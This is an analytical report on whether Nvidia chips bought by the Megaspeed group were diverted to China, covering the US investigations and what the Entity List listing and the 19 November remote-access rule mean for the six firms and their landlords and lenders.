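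The customs figures suggest that at least this order went ahead, and the timing fits Apex's February 2026 deadline for the matching computing capacity. If it did, somebody delivered more than 17,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to the group five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

A customs record of chips entering Malaysia, even at a late date, does not show that they were diverted to China. The chips could have been installed in a rack in Johor and stayed there. To show that chips had reached China, an investigator would need further evidence, such as an export declaration, a serial number traced to China or a count that found chips missing.

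### The missing hardware

Bloomberg also found that the group had imported more hardware than it had running, according to the aggregator Crypto News Navigator, which gives no figure for the difference. Such a gap is suspicious but has ordinary explanations. Running 136,000 GPUs would take roughly 180 megawatts before cooling, while the group's largest known lease is for 96 megawatts. If the servers arrived faster than the group could find powered space for them, many would have been sitting in warehouses.

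Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia may not have known about every sale, because it sells many of its chips to server makers, which then sell the finished machines to other buyers. The shortfall therefore does not show that 50,000 chips went missing. If Nvidia made its count before the November 2025 shipment, that shipment would explain about a third of the shortfall.

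The error still matters because inspectors use the sales count to decide whether any chips are missing. Suppose the true number was 136,000 and Nvidia's list had only 86,000. An inspector who found 86,000 chips would conclude that none were missing, even though 50,000 were unaccounted for.

Nvidia's inspections do not settle the matter either. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips that included. The second answer suggests that the first checks were incomplete.

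Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of the eight said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. The operators may have known the tenant as Speedmatrix, or the servers may have moved between Nvidia's visit and Bloomberg's questions. Nvidia may also have given officials an incorrect list. Nvidia could easily resolve the discrepancy by publishing the dates of its visits and the serial numbers it checked.

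Those visits are now out of date. Stanciuc does not name Megaspeed's largest landlord but reports that it has since dropped the company as a tenant. Megaspeed would have to move any servers it kept there, so even a perfect count from 2025 would not show where the chips are today.

### Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre

The strongest evidence of restricted chips inside China concerns the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. Bloomberg identified Blackwell hardware there from loan documents that companies had filed with Chinese regulators, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

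One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 rack to a local bank as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, or about US$14 million. The documents, submitted in November 2026, included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, but said the company complies with all applicable laws.

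A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips.

This is much better evidence than a gap in a count, because a borrower that invents collateral risks a fraud case and the serial number matched a real product. The size of Shuoyao's loan is a little odd, since Speedmatrix agreed to pay only US$3.2 million for a similar rack. The bank may have taken other security too, or the rack may have cost far more in China, where buyers cannot get one legally without a US licence.

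The filings do not show how the rack reached Shanghai. Bloomberg noted that such equipment often passes through several hands, and that smugglers often send it first to a country without restrictions. Malaysia is one of many places that would fit that description.

None of the six firms appears in Stan's account of the loan documents. Gigabyte made the rack, whereas Speedmatrix's large known orders all went to Aivres. Both facts make it unlikely that the rack is one of the 249 that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025, although the group could have bought Gigabyte machines that nobody has reported.

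The link to Megaspeed is through Huang and through Shuoyao. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", confirming that the two had done some business. Shuoyao could have rented computing power, or sold Megaspeed a service, without receiving any hardware.

The amounts are also small compared with the group's imports. At eight GPUs per server, the 32 H200 servers hold 256 GPUs, and the GB300 rack holds another 72. Even if all of them came from Megaspeed, which nobody has shown, they would be about 0.24% of the 136,000 imported.

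### Other shipments through South-East Asia

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs smuggled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about US$13.4 million in total, an average of US$268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-GPU server.

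C4ADS discusses Megaspeed separately, under the heading of opaque ownership, and is concerned that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Its summary attributes none of the 50 shipments to Megaspeed or the six firms. Readers can easily miss this because the report is about how chips reach China and presents Megaspeed's US$4.6 billion in imports alongside the diverted shipments.

C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it could count only chips explicitly named in documents. That is a fair point, but it applies to every importer in the region. The shipments make diversion through Malaysia more plausible in general but add little to the case against Speedmatrix.

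### The investigations

Most of the dates below come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated 16 November, which gives the US government's account. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) covers the request of late 2024, which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described to lawmakers. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* reports the subpoenas.

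| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials check Megaspeed in person and interview Alice Huang |
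| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Malaysia's trade ministry confirms that it is checking for re-exports |
| Around the start of December 2026 | The Justice Department subpoenas Nvidia |

The June 2025 visit was an end-use check, in which officials verify that a buyer is using controlled goods where and how it said it would. The two departments did not say what the agents found. The agents could examine documents and question people in Singapore, but the group's known servers were mostly in Malaysia, so they would have had to travel to Johor to count chips. The visit also took place five months before the GB300 shipment.

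In the same statement, the departments said Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive at the time of the interview, which suggests she was still running the business long after she left its board. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to a headline in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

Accounts differ on how hard the Commerce Department pursued the case. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that investigators were months into their work when it "came to a sudden halt", as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. The departments issued their joint statement a week after the newspaper's story and said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting.

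The two accounts could both be true. Commerce could have stopped its own work because the Justice Department had taken over, which is common once a case becomes criminal. But the departments gave no date for the handover, so it is impossible to tell whether Commerce stopped for that reason or the case stalled for a while.

The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed as far as the law allows over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Their statement did not mention any of the six firms. No charge against Megaspeed or any of the six had become public by 7 December 2026. The departments pointed out that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, so the lack of charges here does not reflect a general reluctance to bring such cases.

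Investigators may still be looking at some of the six companies. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering Megaspeed "and other companies", without naming the others. Nvidia is not the focus of the inquiry, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive. The subpoenas to Nvidia also concern the alleged diversion of products made by Super Micro Computer, an American server maker.

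Less is public about Singapore's inquiry. Singaporean officials took part in the June 2025 check, and Singapore's authorities later detained Huang. In late summer 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, to ask whether BIS had a role in the detention. No report describes what the police were investigating or any charges against Huang.

In mid-November 2026, Singapore also charged a Chinese national over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The article covers the Malaysian checks on Speedmatrix as a separate matter.

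Malaysia is best placed to find out whether chips left Johor, but customs declarations will not be enough, because a smuggler would lie on the export form or not file one. Malaysian officials would have to search warehouses as well as server racks. They had published no findings by late November.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

Nvidia has repeatedly said it has found no evidence of diversion. It also considers the group's rental business permitted cloud activity. That was a reasonable reading of US law at the time, as long as the group was not buying on behalf of a Chinese company.

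Nvidia's statements about when it stopped supplying Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, that the ban remains in place, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Around August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Huang, according to a person familiar with the call.

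These statements are consistent if Nvidia voluntarily stopped selling in June 2025 and asked the government only whether it was required to stop. The joint statement supports the June date. But the ban did not keep new chips from the group, and 17,544 GB300s are far too many to be spare parts. Most likely, Nvidia refused direct sales while Aivres kept filling Speedmatrix's order with chips it already had or could get elsewhere. As of November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Nvidia could have withdrawn at any time.

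Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Cheong reported that the company said on 12 November it was ready to cooperate with US authorities beyond BIS. Its main answer to the suspicions is an American law firm's count of its GPUs, which CNA quoted as a "comprehensive census".

A census could show whether Megaspeed physically diverted chips to China. The law firm would need to record the serial number of every chip or server, wherever it was, and compare the list with sales records from Aivres and Nvidia. If all the chips and servers sold were found in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, it would be very hard to argue that Megaspeed had shipped large quantities to China. If thousands were missing, Megaspeed would have to explain where they went.

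A count that starts from Megaspeed's own inventory would be much less useful, because the inventory might omit chips that had already left. Megaspeed is also paying the law firm, and American lawyers normally keep their work for a client confidential, so the company could choose not to release a bad result. It had published no figures by early December. Even a perfect count would not show who is renting the chips, because a chip in a Johor rack has the same serial number whoever is using it.

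## What the listing changes for the six firms

The listing restricts the six firms' supply of equipment, parts and software, but does not require them to switch off any machines. Sellers now need a US licence to supply them with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. A separate US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts advanced chips in the region and the renting of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the heaviest pressure has come from landlords and lenders, although US law did not require them to drop the group.

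### One server in Johor

Suppose one of the eight-GPU H200 servers Speedmatrix ordered is now in a rented rack in Johor. The table shows what Speedmatrix could do with it.

| Step | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Keep running the server, or move it to another building in Malaysia | No |
| Get a replacement GPU | Yes, even if the GPU is already in Malaysia |
| Send the server to California for repair | Only to bring it back |
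| Download free public software | Generally no |
| Download software that the maker gives only to customers | Yes |
| Sell the server to an unlisted Malaysian company | Yes, but because of the 19 November rule |
| Sell it to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | Generally no, if Speedmatrix reports the sale |
| Hand it to Megaspeed or Apex | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The Entity List applies when a listed company is the buyer, a recipient or the end user of goods. A transfer within a country means a change of user or use, so moving a server across Johor is not a transfer if Speedmatrix keeps using it in the same way.

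Getting spare parts is the most immediate problem. Standing exceptions let exporters send some goods without a licence, but most do not apply to listed companies, as 日本時事新聞 explains. An Nvidia GPU is subject to the EAR, though a fan or cable made in Asia with no American content may not be. Speedmatrix could keep most of its machines running for a while by taking parts from one broken server to repair another. The Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed replacement parts after June 2025, but it is unclear whether the listing ended that permission.

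A technician can still repair the server with parts Speedmatrix already owns, because labour alone is generally not an export. But the EAR also cover technology, including unpublished repair manuals. Speedmatrix would need a Malaysian permit to send the server back to Aivres in California, and Aivres would need a US licence to return it.

Similarly, Speedmatrix can probably still download Nvidia's public drivers, but not firmware or paid programs that suppliers reserve for customers. The Chinese phone maker Huawei had the same problem after its 2019 listing, when it could use open-source Android but lost Google's own apps on new phones. Without updates, the server would keep working but gradually become less secure, and customers with valuable data might leave.

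The Entity List does not cover sales in which the listed company is only the seller, so it does not stop the six firms from reselling their servers. A Malaysian buyer would still need to wait for a licence under the 19 November rule. An American cloud company would be the easiest buyer because of that rule's exemption. Any buyer would need to check a server's history, because the EAR forbid people to buy or service goods they know were exported illegally. BIS also tells American companies that dealings "of any nature" with listed parties carry a red flag, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

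The listing makes sales within the group much harder. Megaspeed companies once agreed to an internal sale of 200 H200 servers. A similar sale between two listed companies would now need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The same would apply if Apex tried to claim the servers that Speedmatrix pledged to it.

### Shipments already on the way

BIS made an exception for goods already moving when it filed the rule. Suppliers have until 23 December 2026 to complete a delivery on the old terms if the goods were on board a ship, plane or other vehicle on 23 November, were being sent to fill an actual order and needed no new licence before the listing. A server that was packed but still in a warehouse does not qualify.

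The listing's exception is more useful for ordinary parts than for advanced chips, because advanced chips bound for Malaysia already needed a licence from 19 November, four days before the listing. The 19 November rule has its own 30-day exception for some shipments under way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A rack of GB300s that left California on 10 November would have to meet the conditions of both exceptions, and the earlier deadline falls around 19 December. If the rack left on 21 November, the listing's exception would not help, because the supplier already needed a licence.

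### Limits of the listing

The Entity List is much narrower than the US Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes property held by Americans and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and companies on it. BIS has not frozen the six firms' bank accounts or seized their servers. The firms can still collect payments, pay rent and sign contracts, although a bank or landlord may refuse to deal with them because of the risk.

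The listing also does not ban the six firms from renting computing power or renting it out. BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS has similarly held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export unless they can download it. Speedmatrix could therefore still use some software online that a supplier could not send it.

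The listing does not cover Alibaba Group because BIS named only Apex. The Entity List currently covers a listed company and any branch in the same country that is not a separate legal person. Parents, sister companies and subsidiaries are separate legal persons, so the list covers them only if BIS names each one. Lazada, which shares Apex's building, can buy American goods on the same terms as before.

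### The 50 percent rule

The suspended Affiliates Rule would change this for subsidiaries. Its 50 percent threshold counts indirect holdings and adds together the shares of different listed owners, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule would cover a new company owned 30 percent by Megaspeed and 20 percent by Swiftdata.

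BIS wrote the rule because listed companies could set up new firms faster than officials could list them. The first suspension was part of a US-China trade truce, so whether the rule returns after 10 January 2027 probably depends more on trade talks between the two countries than on Megaspeed.

If the rule came back in January, it would probably add only one or two known members of the group:

- **Megaspeed Australia** would be covered if Megaspeed still owns at least half of it.
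- **The one unidentified subsidiary** in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts would be covered if Megaspeed has kept at least half of it and it is outside the United States.
- **The Delaware company** would not be covered, because the rule applies only to foreign companies.
- **Alibaba and its other subsidiaries** would not be covered. Apex does not own them, and the rule does not extend restrictions from a subsidiary to its parent.
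- **WFCT Cayman Holdings**, which owns MSFusion, and **the owners of Swiftdata** would stay outside for the same reason.

The Affiliates Rule would have a bigger effect on companies that do not exist yet. If Megaspeed registered a new Malaysian subsidiary today, the Entity List would not cover it until BIS named it, whereas under the rule it would be covered from its first day.

BIS also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. Any other company that Kai Kang or Tan Yong Pong runs would therefore deserve extra checks, even if no listed company owned any of it. An exporter who knew that a listed company had a stake in a customer, but not how large it was, would have to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that applied. BIS could penalise an illegal sale even if the seller was honestly mistaken about ownership. A subsidiary could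 ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it, but would have to show that it posed no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner.

### The rule of 19 November

The 19 November rule addresses the gap left by the old opinions on cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments. In the press release, BIS also credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation and fits reports that other departments were impatient with Commerce.

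The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also requires a supplier to get a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies are also covered, as they are under the older headquarters rule.

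BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia rates one GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 180,000 × 16, or 2.88 million units, so five racks cross the threshold. The 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered come to about 717 million, almost 60 times the threshold. About 95 of the H200 servers would also cross it, and Speedmatrix agreed to buy more than 3,000.

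Splitting the machines between buildings would not necessarily help, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Its rules also cover later changes of use, so the owner or operator of a data centre may need a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer years after the chips arrived.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that those that carry on without one after that will "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest shopping sites, so it might argue that part of Apex's use qualifies, but it has not said what Apex used the computing power for.

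The effects on each firm, leaving the listing aside, would be as follows:

| Firm | Buying advanced chips | Supplying or renting computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix | Licence needed in Malaysia | Licence probably needed to keep serving Apex |
| Apex | Licence already needed since November 2023, because its ultimate parent is in China | Its suppliers need a licence above the threshold, unless the recommender exemption applies |
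| PT Megaspeed International | Licence needed in Indonesia or Malaysia | Licence probably needed if the Indonesian project went ahead and serves Apex |
| MSFusion | Licence needed for its planned data centre | No effect until it has a data centre and large Chinese customers |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Licence needed in Thailand | Depends on customers whom no report has identified |
| Swiftdata | Licence needed in Singapore | No known computing service |

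The November 2023 date for Apex comes from *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS had issued that requirement in October 2023.

Speedmatrix has the most at stake in the data-centre part of the rule. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If it still does, somebody probably needs a licence by February. Future export restrictions are less of a threat to Speedmatrix than to other operators, because it already faces harsher ones.

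The rule may also matter for what the group did earlier. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. If prosecutors brought a case over Speedmatrix's work for Apex, they could rely on those assertions, while defence lawyers could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

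All six firms would therefore have needed licences for new Nvidia chips even if BIS had never listed them. The listing makes a refusal much more likely and extends the licence requirement to ordinary goods. The wider requirement could matter a good deal to MSFusion, which has land but no data centre. US-made generators, cooling machines and electrical equipment are subject to the EAR, so if MSFusion were refused licences, it would have to build without them or sell the site.

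### Getting off the list

A listed company can ask the End-User Review Committee in writing to remove it or change its entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that an application takes 15 hours to prepare. Approval requires a unanimous vote, which is the hard part because several departments had pressed for months to have Megaspeed listed.

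日本時事新聞 reports that in August 2026 BIS took a Turkish company off the list and deleted two addresses from the entry of a company in Hong Kong. PT Megaspeed International could ask BIS to correct the country in its own entry, but that would not lift the restrictions.

MSFusion may have the best chance of removal from the list among the group's present and former companies. It could support its claim to independence by telling the committee who owns WFCT and where the money for the Johor land came from. Speedmatrix would need to give something closer to a full account of its chips.

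Apex would gain less from removal from the Entity List than Alibaba's firm response might suggest, because its suppliers would still need a licence for advanced chips. Removal would mainly help Apex buy ordinary American goods and help Alibaba repair its reputation.

A lawsuit would be as difficult for the other firms as for Alibaba. Changji Esquel Textile, a cotton spinner in Xinjiang, China, sued after BIS listed it in 2020 over forced labour, arguing that export control law did not allow a listing on that ground. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a decision not to suspend the listing, finding that the company was unlikely to show a clear breach of the law. The six firms would probably have a weaker argument than Changji Esquel, because diversion is a much more obvious concern of export control than forced labour.

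### Landlords, lenders and customers

The data-centre operator DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported the decision, citing unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* that DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing, and told them it would formally end the relationship within 90 days.

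Eighteen megawatts could run about 1,800 eight-GPU servers, not counting cooling. That is a lot of hardware for Speedmatrix to move, but less than 1 percent of the roughly 2.3 gigawatts that DayOne's customers have booked. DayOne used to be called GDS International, so the 18 megawatts may be covered by the US$66 million GDS lease in Megaspeed's internal documents.

US law did not require DayOne to act. Floor space, Malaysian electricity and cooling water are not subject to the EAR, although a landlord would need a licence to supply Speedmatrix with an American network switch. But DayOne had strong commercial reasons to act. It has paused plans to sell shares in the United States, and Bloomberg's sources said it could revive them in 2027 only if it removed every link to Megaspeed. Its biggest customer is ByteDance, a Chinese company, so DayOne may also need licences from BIS under the 19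 November rule, and keeping a listed tenant could hurt its applications.

Malaysia's warning about the seven companies has also discouraged landlords from dealing with them. The investment agency's notice advises operators "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" them, according to the trade ministry, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. This goes further than the US listing, which does not restrict leases. The notice is advice, but few operators are likely to ignore it, because they depend on the Malaysian government for approvals and on American companies for chips.

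Some of the group's commercial trouble began before the listing. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, after the US investigation had started. Five days before the listing, Dina (2026) reported in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citi and JPMorgan had since added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge. If other lenders ask for similar terms, landlords could lose financing over a tenant they are legally allowed to keep.

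The reports on DayOne do not mention any decision by YTL, whose 96-megawatt lease was the group's largest listed in the internal documents. Speedmatrix can legally move its servers from DayOne to another Malaysian building, but it has to find an operator willing to take them. If it cannot, it will stop earning money from the servers.

That would also be a serious problem for Apex, whose supply agreement with Megaspeed runs until March 2028. Apex could ask for its deposits back, but Megaspeed may have spent most of the money on servers that are now hard to sell to anyone but American companies. No report so far shows whether Apex is still renting from the group.
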